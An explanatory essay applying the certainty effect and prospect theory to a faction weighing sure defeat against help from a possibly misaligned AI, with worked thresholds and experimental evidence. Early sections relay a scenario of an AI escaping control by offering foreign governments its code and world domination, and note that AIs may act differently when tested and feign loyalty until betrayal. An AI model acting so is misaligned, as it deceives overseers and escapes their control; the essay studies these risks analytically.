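# The certainty effect in choosing between sure defeat and help from a possibly dangerous AI

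## The choice between sure defeat and a risky AI ally

The certainty effect is people's tendency to give sure outcomes more weight, relative to merely probable ones, than their probabilities warrant. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the effect in 1979, building on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about lotteries that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Most experiments since then have used modest sums of money. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence describe a similar choice with far larger stakes, in which a group that expects to lose to a human enemy can avoid defeat by relying on an AI system that may turn out to be an enemy too.

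*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the choice facing states that are racing to build more capable AI as "risk omnicide or lose", and says some leaders might take the gamble. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) relays a scenario from Lukas Gloor that is closer to a literal offer of help. An AI trying to escape its makers' control could send its source code to foreign governments and promise them world domination. It would do best to choose governments with little to lose.

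### The faction's options

A faction at war with a human enemy can accept or refuse an AI's help. If it refuses, it loses the war, a loss of size D. If it accepts, it holds off the enemy, but with probability q the AI proves hostile and causes a catastrophe of size C, which is larger than D. With probability 1 − q the AI keeps its side of the bargain and the faction loses nothing.

A "hostile" AI here means a misaligned one, whose aims conflict with those of the people who use it. It need not bear them any malice. Rendall and his co-authors borrow Stephen Hawking's example of someone who builds a hydroelectric dam and floods the ants in the valley without hating them. Milder conflicts of aims are common. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a client who leaves investments to an adviser despite resenting the fees,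 and a patient whose doctor spends less time on the case than the patient would like. Both arrangements make sense because the benefit of the expert's skill outweighs the harm from the conflict.

Inspecting the AI won't reliably show the faction whether it would betray them. Training rewards a system for what it does and leaves its reasons largely unknown, as Rendall and colleagues explain, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour. Current frontier systems can also often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently when they can. An AI that meant to betray the faction would have good reason to be helpful until the war was over. A clean record therefore lowers q less than it would for a human ally, and q remains a matter of judgement.

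### Expected value and the acceptance threshold

In decision theory, a prospect is an option described by its possible outcomes and the probability of each. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) gives the example of a lottery ticket with a 0.01 chance of winning $1,000 and a 0.99 chance of losing $1. Its expected value is the sum of the outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, which is 0.01 × $1,000 − 0.99 × $1 = $9.01. Someone who bought thousands of such tickets would gain about that much per ticket on average.

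The faction's two prospects are:

- Refuse: lose D with probability 1. Expected value −D.
- Accept: lose C with probability q, lose nothing with probability 1 − q. Expected value −qC.

Accepting has the higher expected value when qC is smaller than D. Dividing both sides by C gives the rule:

accept if q < D/C

The stake ratio, D/C, is the loss from defeat as a share of the loss from an AI catastrophe. The acceptance threshold is the highest q at which the faction still prefers to accept. For a faction that goes by expected value, the threshold equals the stake ratio. If D = 50 and C = 100, for example, the threshold is 50%. At q = 30%, the expected loss from accepting is 30, compared with a sure loss of 50 from defeat, so the faction should accept. At q = 60%, the expected loss is 60, so it should refuse.

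The choice therefore depends almost entirely on how bad defeat is compared with catastrophe, and formal work on AI races has included this comparison from the start. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. A team's own success scores 1, an AI disaster 0 and a rival's success 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". Compared with its own success, a team loses e if a rival wins and 1 if there is a disaster, so e is the stake ratio. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins. At e = 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than disaster, and under the expected-value rule it would accept any risk of disaster short of certainty to avoid sure defeat. In this model, lowering e always lowers the chance of disaster.

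They also noted that e could exceed 1, for teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's triumph, but set that case aside. There, D is greater than C, and the faction should accept whatever q is. Herrmann and colleagues make the same point: it can make sense to hand a decision even to an agent who is working against you, if the worst of that agent's options is still better for you than the best of your own. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", taken literally, puts the stake ratio above 1. *Superintelligence Strategy* interprets the slogan more weakly, as the view that losing was worse than *risking* nuclear war. A person can hold that view and still think nuclear war much worse than defeat, if the risk seems small enough.

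Treating defeat as at least as bad as catastrophe is hard to defend when catastrophe means the end of everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* allows this as a limiting case, and other modellers have assumed it for convenience. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets the two losses equal but says this is probably unrealistic, since states would likely rather be conquered by humans than killed by AIs. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, the model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) lets the harm from uncontrolled AI exceed the benefit of winning. Once that harm is great enough, two rival states each do better by pausing than by racing. At intermediate levels of harm, the leading state may pause while the trailing one, with a small chance of overtaking, still races.

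An argument about peacetime shows most clearly how widely reasonable-looking ratios can vary. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 with it if all goes well. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. In the faction's terms, refusing gives up 1,360 years and catastrophe loses 1,400, so the stake ratio is 1,360/1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years, refusing would give up 20 of a possible 60 years, and the threshold would drop to 33%. Both figures count only people now living. Anyone who also counts the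 generations that extinction would prevent has a much larger C and a lower threshold.

At the other extreme is a limit from the Manhattan Project, where some scientists feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of that at three in a million. Read as an acceptance threshold, his figure would mean that going without the bomb was about three millionths as bad as igniting the atmosphere. Compton probably didn't calculate it that way, but under the rule any limit on risk implies a claim about relative losses, which people arguing over the limit often leave unstated.

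### Expected utility and the independence axiom

Expected value works well for quantities such as dollars or years, but badly when equal amounts matter unequally. A traveller with exactly $20 for the last train home would be foolish to stake it on a fair coin toss for $40 or nothing, although the expected value is $20 either way. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, instead weights each outcome's utility, or how much it matters to the person, by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* summarizes the theory as choosing the act with the highest expected utility. Its examples are everyday choices, such as whether to take a biology degree that may lead to a good job or to debt, and whether to see a doctor when the visit may be a waste of money.

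The threshold in the faction's rule is still D/C, but D is now the drop in utility from survival to defeat, and C is the drop from survival to catastrophe. Under the theory, we can measure this ratio by asking the faction's leaders at what q they would find the two options equally good. If they answer 30%, defeat lies 30% of the way down in utility from survival to catastrophe.

That measurement assumes that the leaders take probabilities at face value. Leaders who give extra weight to defeat because it is certain will also name a high q, and this one answer can't distinguish them from leaders who simply dread defeat more. Telling them apart requires another choice in which the losses are the same but defeat is no longer certain.

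The independence axiom determines how a person should make that further choice. It holds that a part two options share should not affect the choice between them. Someone who would rather eat Thai food than Italian tonight should also prefer "heads we eat Thai, tails we stay in" to "heads we eat Italian, tails we stay in", because both options include staying in on tails. Formally, if a person prefers prospect P to prospect Q, then for any third prospect R and any probability α above zero, that person should prefer getting P with probability α and R otherwise to getting Q with probability α and R otherwise.

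Suppose the enemy has a 50% chance of calling off its attack, in which case nothing bad happens whether the faction accepts or refuses. Refusing now carries a 50% chance of losing D, and accepting carries a q/2 chance of losing C. Because the added 50% chance of no loss is the same for both options, the axiom requires the faction to choose as it did before. Comparing expected losses gives the same result, since half of qC is less than half of D exactly when qC is less than D. A faction that accepts the AI at q = 60% when defeat is sure, but refuses it when both dangers are halved, violates the axiom, and no value of D/C can explain both choices. Independence is one of the four axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility, and it is the contested one. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* describes the other three as relatively uncontroversial.

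### What the simple case leaves out

Real outcomes come in more than two kinds. Defeats range from losing a province to extermination, and an AI could betray its allies only partly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* answers the same objection to its own two-outcome model by noting that, in expected-value terms, some single probability of a very bad outcome always leads to the same conclusions as the full range of outcomes. This reply works for expected-value reasoning, but it doesn't apply to people who weight sure and probable outcomes differently.

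The case also assumes that the help always works. Let h be the chance that a loyal AI saves the faction. A faction that accepts help loses C if the AI betrays it, which has probability q, and D if the AI is loyal but fails. The threshold becomes hD/(C − (1 − h)D), so the faction should accept less risk of betrayal when the help is less reliable. With D = 50 and C = 100, the threshold falls from 50% to about 44% if h is 80%.

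The faction has only two options, and a truce, if one were available, could change the answer completely. A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out when two rivals could keep an agreement that neither builds superintelligence. If extinction is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of it is enough to make the agreement stable, and at 99 times a 1% risk is enough. The result doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because nobody loses while the agreement holds. The faction's D matters so much only because options like a truce have been excluded.

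The faction's calculation also assumes that the AI's help will be limited to one task. Herrmann and colleagues prove that handing an agent one type of problem can be rational despite serious conflicts of aims, whereas being willing to hand it every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment. An AI strong enough to turn a war may not stop at the task it was given.

Finally, the case is simplified so that everyone accepts the same q, D and C. In practice, experts disagree widely on q. Roussel and colleagues set the risk from racing at 15% in their model, based on median forecasts of human extinction around 5% and surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on that scale. A faction with a stake ratio of one tenth would accept the AI's help if q were 5% and refuse it if q were 15%. People can also disagree about C, because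 an AI catastrophe would harm the enemy and bystanders too, and a faction that counts only its own dead will set C lower than the rest of the world would.

### One risk as a fact, the other as a number

A general tells the faction's council that the war is lost, and an engineer tells it that there is a 30% chance the AI will turn on them. The expected-value rule weights each loss by its probability, so D counts in full, C counts at 30%, and the stake ratio decides the choice. But the general's report is also a forecast, and he gave no probability. If people give extra weight to outcomes presented as certain, the wording of the briefing has already moved the threshold. Finding the size of that shift under prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose, requires some calculation.

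There is old evidence that the shift can be large. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* describes a 1966 experiment by Williams in which people were indifferent between losing 100 for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of losing 200 and a 20% chance of losing nothing. The stake ratio is one half, as in the faction's example, so the expected-value threshold is 50%. The subjects were willing to accept an 80% chance of the larger loss, which makes the average loss 160. The gambles were over money, and nobody knows whether the figure would hold for a war.

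No experiment turned up that poses the faction's exact choice, so the evidence comes from related choices. The nearest experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired 338 online participants as rival companies. In each round a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which paid more immediately and moved it one and a half steps. The player who got furthest won a prize, but every Unsafe choice raised the risk that a winner would lose all earnings from the task, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

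Neither preregistered prediction held up. Players facing a 60% ceiling and players facing a 90% ceiling chose Unsafe equally often, and a separate test of each player's risk appetite did not predict their choices. The finding in the title, that players who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more, came from exploratory analysis and is fragile. The link with race position was statistically significant in one full version of the regression (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). A rival's Unsafe move in the previous round was a much more consistent predictor. Nobody in the game faced sure defeat, since players who were behind could still catch up. The danger came from the player's own haste, and no AI offered help.

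## The Allais paradox and the extra weight given to certainty

Research on the certainty effect began with two choices that Allais published in 1953. The first is between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million.

Many people take the sure 100 million and then, in the other pair, go for the 500 million. It feels reasonable. A 1% chance of ending up with nothing seems a foolish thing to add to a fortune already in hand, whereas 10% and 11% look much the same and the bigger prize decides it. But expected utility theory rules the combination out, as a draw of 100 numbered tickets makes clear (prizes in millions of francs):

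| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 100 million | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gamble against it | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| 11% chance of 100 million | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 10% chance of 500 million | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options in a pair, so by the independence axiom they should not affect the choice. The two pairs are identical on tickets 1 to 11. Someone who prefers the sure 100 million should therefore also prefer the 11% chance of 100 million.

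Algebra leads to the same conclusion. Let u be the person's utility function, with u(0) = 0 and amounts in millions. If the person chooses the sure 100 million, then u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100), which simplifies to 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500). If the person chooses a 10% chance of 500 million over an 11% chance of 100 million, then 0.10u(500) > 0.11u(100). No utility function satisfies both inequalities, whatever the person's attitude to risk.

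### Smaller prizes and the same reversal

Few people have settled preferences about sums as large as the 500 million francs in Allais's problem. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, tested versions with smaller, hypothetical prizes on students and university staff, mainly in Israel, where a typical family then earned about 3,000 Israeli pounds a month.

| Problem | Safer option | Riskier option | Chose safer | Chose riskier |
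|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 for certain | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 82% | 18% |
| 2 | 34% chance of 2,400 | 33% chance of 2,500 | 17% | 83% |
| 3 | 3,000 for certain | 80% chance of 4,000 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 35% | 65% |

Problems 1 and 2 have Allais's structure, and 61% of respondents gave the majority answer to both. The majority answers to Problems 3 and 4 also contradict each other. Taking the sure 3,000 in Problem 3 means that u(3,000) > 0.80u(4,000), so 3,000 is worth more than four fifths as much as 4,000. Taking the 20% chance of 4,000 in Problem 4 means that 0.20u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000), so 3,000 is worth less than four fifths as much as 4,000.

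The choices in the two pairs violate the axiom in different ways. Going from Problem 1 to Problem 2 removes a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, which is a common-consequence change. Going from Problem 3 to Problem 4 divides every chance of winning by four, which is a common-ratio change. The faction can face either kind of change. When the enemy may call off its attack and both dangers halve, it faces a common-ratio change.

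As an example of a common-consequence change, suppose there is a 50% chance that the war ends before the AI can act. If that early ending would be defeat, refusing the AI means certain defeat. If the enemy would go home instead, refusing means a 50% chance of defeat. The early ending is the same whether the faction accepts or refuses, so under expected utility theory the choice should not depend on whether that ending is defeat or the enemy going home.

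Ordinary risk aversion can't explain the reversal. In expected utility theory, each extra pound matters less to a risk-averse person than the one before. Suppose utility is the square root of the money won. The sure 3,000 is then worth 54.8 and the 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 50.6, so this person chooses the safer option in Problem 3. In Problem 4 the values are 13.7 and 12.6, so the person chooses the safer option again, but only 35% of respondents did.

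A dislike of widely spread outcomes is not enough to explain the certainty effect either. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that it would lead people to accept a sure loss rather than risk a larger one, but most of their respondents preferred to gamble.

The effect also appears when the prizes aren't money. When people chose between a certain one-week tour of England and a 50% chance of three weeks in England, France and Italy, 78% took the week in England. When the chances fell to 10% for the week in England and 5% for the longer trip, 67% preferred the longer trip.

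### Bets on the Dow Jones index

Wars don't come with exact odds, as lotteries do. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) tested whether the certainty effect persists when people aren't given probabilities. They asked 156 money managers at a workshop to choose between prospects that depended on the next day's move in the Dow Jones index.

One prospect paid $25,000 whatever the index did. The other paid $25,000 if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more than 35. In this choice, 68% of the managers chose the sure $25,000.

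The experimenters then removed the $25,000 that both prospects paid below 30 points. The managers now chose between $25,000 for a rise of at least 30 points and $75,000 for a rise of more than 35, and 77% took the $75,000 prospect. Overall, 53% of the managers switched from the sure $25,000 to the $75,000 prospect.

A version based on a Stanford–Berkeley football game gave a similar result. The prizes were $10 and $30, and one student in ten was actually paid. Of the 98 students, 46% made the inconsistent pair of choices.

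So the effect also appears in people who handle risk for a living, and with events that nobody can assign exact odds to. These cases are closer to the council's position than a lottery is. But defeat is certain only in the general's opinion, while the managers' $25,000 was certain because it didn't depend on the index.

### How robust the effect is

In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding", though textbooks tend to present it as a fixed fact about people. The usual pattern appeared in 38 experiments, 27 had no systematic pattern, and 16 had the reverse, with people choosing the gamble over the sure prize and then the safer option when no prize was certain.

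Much of the variation in results came from the design of the experiment. The paradox was more likely when the prizes were large and imaginary, when the sure prize was nearly as big as the top one (2,400 against 2,500, for example), or when the experimenter listed plain probabilities. Describing the same options in stages, or as a number of chances out of a hundred, made it less likely.

Prize size alone could greatly affect how often people show the Allais pattern. In two laboratory tests that Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller ran with imaginary money, 29% of students showed it when the top prize was several million dollars and 5% when it was about $28.

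The reversals came mostly from experiments that split the odds evenly between the larger prize and nothing. Allais's gamble replaces 11 tickets for the sure prize with ten for 500 million and one for nothing. Blavatskyy and colleagues found that the paradox tends to reverse when the split is closer to even.

For the common-ratio effect, the same group collected 143 experimental designs. The usual effect appeared in 85 of them, no systematic effect in 43 and the reverse in 15. The effect was stronger when the chances were cut more sharply, so cutting them to a hundredth, as Allais did in another of his examples, produces more reversals than halving them. A faction that gives the same answer when both its dangers are halved might still change its answer if they fell to a tenth.

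Some economists doubt that even these results show a preference, because careless choices alone can produce part of the pattern. Suppose someone slightly prefers the sure 3,000 in Problem 3. In Problem 4 the gap in expected utility between the options is only a quarter as large, so errors of the same size will more often lead people to choose the option they like less. The share choosing the safer option will drop even though nobody's preferences have changed.

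McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this by asking 900 people online for valuations instead of choices. Participants named the amount that would make two options equally good. Their valuations showed no systematic common-ratio preference.

In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed that valuation tests are themselves biased under common assumptions about noise, and proposed a stricter test based on choices. In the standard models, random errors can pull an 80% majority down towards 50% but not past it. Under their test, an experiment therefore shows the effect only if the majority switches, as it did between Problems 3 and 4.

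Of the 143 designs, 41% show the effect on this test and 7% show its reverse. An unusual enough mixture of people and errors could still produce a switch, but they answered that a test allowing for every such mixture would detect almost nothing. In McGranaghan's own data, the stricter test found the effect and its reverse at the same rate, 10%.

The disagreement comes partly from which probabilities researchers have tested. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) had 2,102 people make choices and valuations across 20 combinations of probabilities, many of them new. The common-ratio and common-consequence effects both appeared as expected near the classic numbers. Across much of the remaining range, the common-ratio effect was modest and the common-consequence effect was strongly reversed.

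People also differed a great deal. The most frequent combination of responses accounted for only 15% of observations, and roughly half of the variation in valuations reflected real differences in preference. The certainty effect is real, but it appears only with some probabilities and payoffs, so whether it applies to the faction depends on how closely the faction's choice resembles those cases.

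### Avoiding zero

In Allais's choices, the sure prize is the only option that can't leave a person with nothing. People might pick it to avoid getting nothing, rather than because it is certain. *Is the Allais Paradox Due to Appeal of Certainty* (Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher, 2020) separated the two motives with six linked choices. In each, the safer option had an 11% chance of $8, and the riskier one had a 10% chance of $10 and a 1% chance of nothing. The remaining 89% paid the same prize under both options, and that prize ranged from $0 to $20 across the six choices.

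Only a shared prize of $8 makes the safer option certain, so a person drawn to certainty should play safe there and gamble in the other five cases. Someone trying to avoid getting nothing may as well gamble when the shared prize is $0, because both options could then pay nothing, but should play safe in the other five.

Of 96 participants, 50 chose consistently with expected utility, 13 showed the zero-avoiding pattern and none showed the certainty pattern. Among 153 online participants offered Allais's payoffs in the millions, 20% fitted the zero-avoiding pattern and 7% fitted the certainty pattern, no more than chance would give.

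In a common-ratio experiment with 198 people, changing the worst outcome from $0 to $1 mostly removed the effect. With $0, 13% made the usual reversal and 7% made the opposite one. With $1, 11% made each kind. In another test with the same people, however, the Allais pattern was statistically significant only in the version without a zero. That result may be noise, because about a fifth of them also chose plainly worse options over better ones.

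Zero avoidance can't be the whole explanation, because Kahneman and Tversky found a reversal where every option could pay nothing. Given a choice between a 90% chance of 3,000 and a 45% chance of 6,000, 86% of respondents chose the 3,000. When the chances were 0.2% and 0.1% for the same prizes, 73% chose the 6,000. Certainty can't explain that reversal either, since neither pair contains a sure thing. People seem to respond unevenly to probabilities along the whole scale, and the jump at certainty is one instance of this.

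### Avoiding difficult sums

The economist Ryan Oprea explains the uneven response differently. In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024), participants valued sets of 100 boxes with money in them. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty. If the set was a lottery, it paid the contents of one box opened at random. If it was a "mirror", it paid the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. A mirror carries no risk, so valuing it at anything other than its average is a mistake.

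Participants undervalued the set with 90 full boxes and overvalued the set with 10, by roughly as much in mirrors as in lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like a preference about risk is error, which people make when an option takes work to evaluate. His tasks included no Allais pairs, but prospect theory explains the Allais paradox by people's uneven response to probability, and his participants showed the same pattern in mirrors, which involve no probabilities. On this view, the sure 3,000 appeals partly because people don't have to work out what it is worth.

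Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity Comment* and attributed the finding to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. In the remaining quarter, the median participant valued mirrors at their average and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

On the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn added that 21% of Oprea's participants valued a worse prospect above a better one, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Careless answers tend towards the middle of the scale, which makes a 10% chance of $25 look overvalued and a 90% chance look undervalued even if the person has no view about either.

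Oprea replied that his results hold for the average, rather than the median, even among participants who made no errors, because their mistakes lean clearly in the direction prospect theory predicts. He also said it was "not quite right" to describe him as rejecting prospect theory, which was always a description of how people choose.

Complexity probably accounts for some of the pattern, but the people who understood the task best mostly treated risky and riskless boxes differently. Kahneman and Tversky's problems were much easier to follow than Oprea's boxes, so confusion is less likely to explain their results. It is also unclear whether a matching mistake in a riskless task proves that the risky choice was a mistake. In *When Are Decisions Improvable*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared this way of identifying bad decisions with two others, and the three methods identified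 different choices.

### What would carry over to the faction

Almost all the Allais experiments offered gains. The faction's choice takes the same form if its leaders think about what each option leaves them with. If they refuse the AI, they will certainly be conquered but survive. If they accept, they keep everything with probability 1 − q and are left with nothing with probability q. The extra weight on certainty then makes refusal more attractive. If the leaders instead think about what they would lose, refusing is a sure loss and accepting is a gamble, so the extra weight on certainty makes accepting more attractive.

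The evidence is strongest when q is small. Of the 11 tickets that matter in Allais's first choice, one pays nothing, so q is about 9%. In Problem 1, it is 1 in 34, or about 3%. A council that puts the chance of betrayal near 50% is in the range where the common-consequence pattern tends to reverse.

The sure outcome should also be nearly as good as the best one, so the stake ratio should be low. On a scale where catastrophe scores 0 and survival scores 100, with C = 100, defeat scores 50 when D = 50 and 90 when D = 10. The classic pattern is therefore most likely in a faction that thinks defeat is bearable and betrayal unlikely, and least likely in a desperate one.

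Blavatskyy and his co-authors suggest that the paradox should be more common when the stakes are large and real, as they would be in a war. In the common-ratio experiments, however, larger real payments went with fewer reversals. The payments in both sets of experiments were worth far less than a country.

Zero avoidance would matter if the council sees an AI catastrophe as the end of everything. Accepting the AI's help would then be the only option that could leave them with nothing, and an aversion to that outcome would make them reluctant to accept even if defeat were not certain. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the enemy settles for one province, whatever the faction does. Defeat is no longer certain, so any special weight on certainty no longer applies, but annihilation is still possible only with the AI. A council that still refuses at the same q may be avoiding annihilation, though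 expected utility could also lead it to refuse.

If getting a dollar instead of nothing is enough to weaken the certainty effect in a laboratory, a zero-averse council might also fear an AI disaster much less if it left a few survivors than if it left none. But extinction is very different from missing a prize, and nobody has tested whether the result carries over. The experiments also don't show whether people are equally drawn to losing nothing, which would pull the council towards the AI when the options are described as losses.

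Complexity is the explanation most likely to apply, because the council's problem is far harder than valuing any box of banknotes. The council can understand "We will lose the war" without calculation, but to value the AI's offer it has to combine a guessed probability with a disaster that none of its members has seen. If Oprea is right, the council will respond too weakly to changes in q, so revising its estimate from 10% to 30% will change its valuation of the offer less than it should.

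Showing the council the calculated expected loss of 30 next to the sure loss of 50 might help a little. But in Oprea's experiments, the mistakes persisted when he made the arithmetic easier.

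## Why a sure loss makes people gamble

When Kahneman and Tversky replaced the prizes in their problems with losses of the same size, the majority preference reversed. In Problem 3, 80% preferred a sure gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of winning 4,000. In Problem 3′, people chose between a sure loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, and 92% took the gamble. The gamble loses 3,200 on average, so they accepted a larger average loss for a 20% chance of losing nothing.

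Kahneman and Tversky named this reversal the reflection effect. The majority switched sides in all five of these problems when gains became losses:

| Problem | Smaller loss | Larger loss | Chose smaller | Chose larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3′ | 3,000 for certain | 80% chance of 4,000 | 8% | 92% |
| 4′ | 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 58% | 42% |
| 7′ | 90% chance of 3,000 | 45% chance of 6,000 | 8% | 92% |
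| 8′ | 0.2% chance of 3,000 | 0.1% chance of 6,000 | 70% | 30% |
| 14′ | 5 for certain | 0.1% chance of 5,000 | 83% | 17% |

Problem 4′ is Problem 3′ with both probabilities cut to a quarter, so under the independence axiom nobody should change their answer. But the share willing to risk the larger loss fell from 92% to 42%. The 58% majority in Problem 4′ is too small to be statistically significant, but a 50-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

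The certainty effect therefore makes a sure loss more repellent, just as it makes a sure gain more attractive.

Problem 14′ shows the opposite tendency. Most people chose to lose 5 for certain rather than face a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000, although the average loss is the same. Prospect theory needs a reference point, a value function and a weighting function to explain both results.

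### The reference point

People judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. This is usually the status quo, but it can be an expectation instead. Kahneman and Tversky gave the example of an unexpected tax deduction from a monthly pay cheque, which feels like a loss rather than a smaller gain. A business owner who weathers a slump better than competitors may see a small loss as a gain.

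People can also be slow to adjust their reference point after a setback. Suppose someone has lost 2,000 in a business venture and can now choose between a sure 1,000 and an even chance of winning 2,000 or nothing. A person who has accepted the loss sees two possible gains and will probably take the sure one. A person who still compares outcomes with what they had before the venture sees a choice between a sure loss of 1,000 and an even chance of losing 2,000 or nothing, and will probably gamble. Kahneman and Tversky thought a similar failure to adapt might explain why people bet more on long shots as a day of betting goes on.

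Williams's subjects accepted an 80% chance of losing 200 to avoid a sure loss of 100. They were also indifferent between no bet and a bet with a 65% chance of winning 100 and a 35% chance of losing 100. Subtracting 100 from every outcome turns this second choice into one between a sure loss of 100 and a 35% chance of losing 200. That shift raised the risk they would accept from 35% to 80%, which shows how much the starting point can matter.

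A council that still compares its situation with the country before the war will see defeat as a loss, but one that gave up hope months ago may already treat occupation as normal. For the second council, accepting the AI's help means risking what remains for a chance to win something back, and prospect theory predicts that this council will be more cautious.

Leaders may also count losses other than territory. Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, gave Dutch members of parliament both money gambles and imaginary political decisions. Votes seemed to affect the politicians' reference point more than policy did. If the council's members are like them, a defeat that costs them their positions may feel like a sure loss even if the peace terms are mild for everyone else.

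Military researchers have applied the same reasoning to soldiers. Hayden and Thomas (1982), in *Risk, decision frames, and experience*, surveyed about 300 US Army officers on choices in combat, finance and their careers. They expected the officers' appetite for risk to shift with the way each decision was presented. Roblyer (2009) ran two experiments with military officers and defence civilians on the decision to attack a target when civilians may die. Roblyer predicted that an officer would weigh the same military benefit and casualties differently depending on whether his side was winning or losing.

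### The value function

Prospect theory replaces utility with a value function, which measures how much a gain or loss matters to the person. The function has a different shape on each side of the reference point. The step from losing 100 to losing 200 feels bigger than the step from losing 1,100 to losing 1,200. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to judging room temperature, where people can tell a change of 3 degrees from a change of 6 more easily than a change of 13 from a change of 16. This diminishing sensitivity makes people cautious about gains and bolder about losses, because each extra amount won or lost matters less than the one before.

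People showed the same tendency when neither option was certain. One option was a 25% chance of losing 6,000. The other was a 25% chance of losing 4,000 and a separate 25% chance of losing 2,000. The average loss is 1,500 in both cases, but 70% preferred the first option.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated the function in 1992 by asking 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford to choose, over three one-hour sessions, between gambles and lists of sure amounts. For an outcome x, their median estimates give:

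v(x) = x^0.88 if x is a gain

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 if x is a loss

The exponent of 0.88 produces the diminishing sensitivity, so losing 100 is about 1.84 times as bad as losing 50, rather than twice as bad. The 2.25 measures loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to matter more than a gain of the same size. For example, the students typically would accept a bet with an even chance of losing $50 only if they could otherwise win about $101.

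Loss aversion, probably the best-known part of prospect theory, doesn't affect the choice when both options are losses, because its coefficient of 2.25 multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out. It would matter only to a council that counts some outcomes as gains, like the one that has already come to terms with defeat.

### The weighting function

The theory also replaces each probability with a decision weight, the influence that a stated probability has on a choice. A decision weight isn't a belief. People may agree that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads and still choose as though a prize on heads were worth less than half its value. For losses, the formula in the 1992 paper is:

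w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

For gains the exponent is 0.61, which bends the curve slightly more. With the loss exponent, the weights come out as follows:

| Stated probability of a loss | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.008 |
| 1% | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.17 |
| 25% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.77 |
| 99% | 0.95 |
| 100% | 1 |

People give small probabilities more weight than they should and large ones less, until the weight jumps to 1 at certainty. Raising a probability from 99% to 100% adds nearly nine times as much weight as raising it by one point near 50%.

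Kahneman and Tversky illustrated the uneven weights with an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser. Someone forced to play Russian roulette can pay to have one bullet removed. Most people say they would pay much more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, although both changes lower the probability of death by 1/6. According to the formula, removing the only bullet lowers the weight on death by 0.23, and removing one of four lowers it by 0.11.

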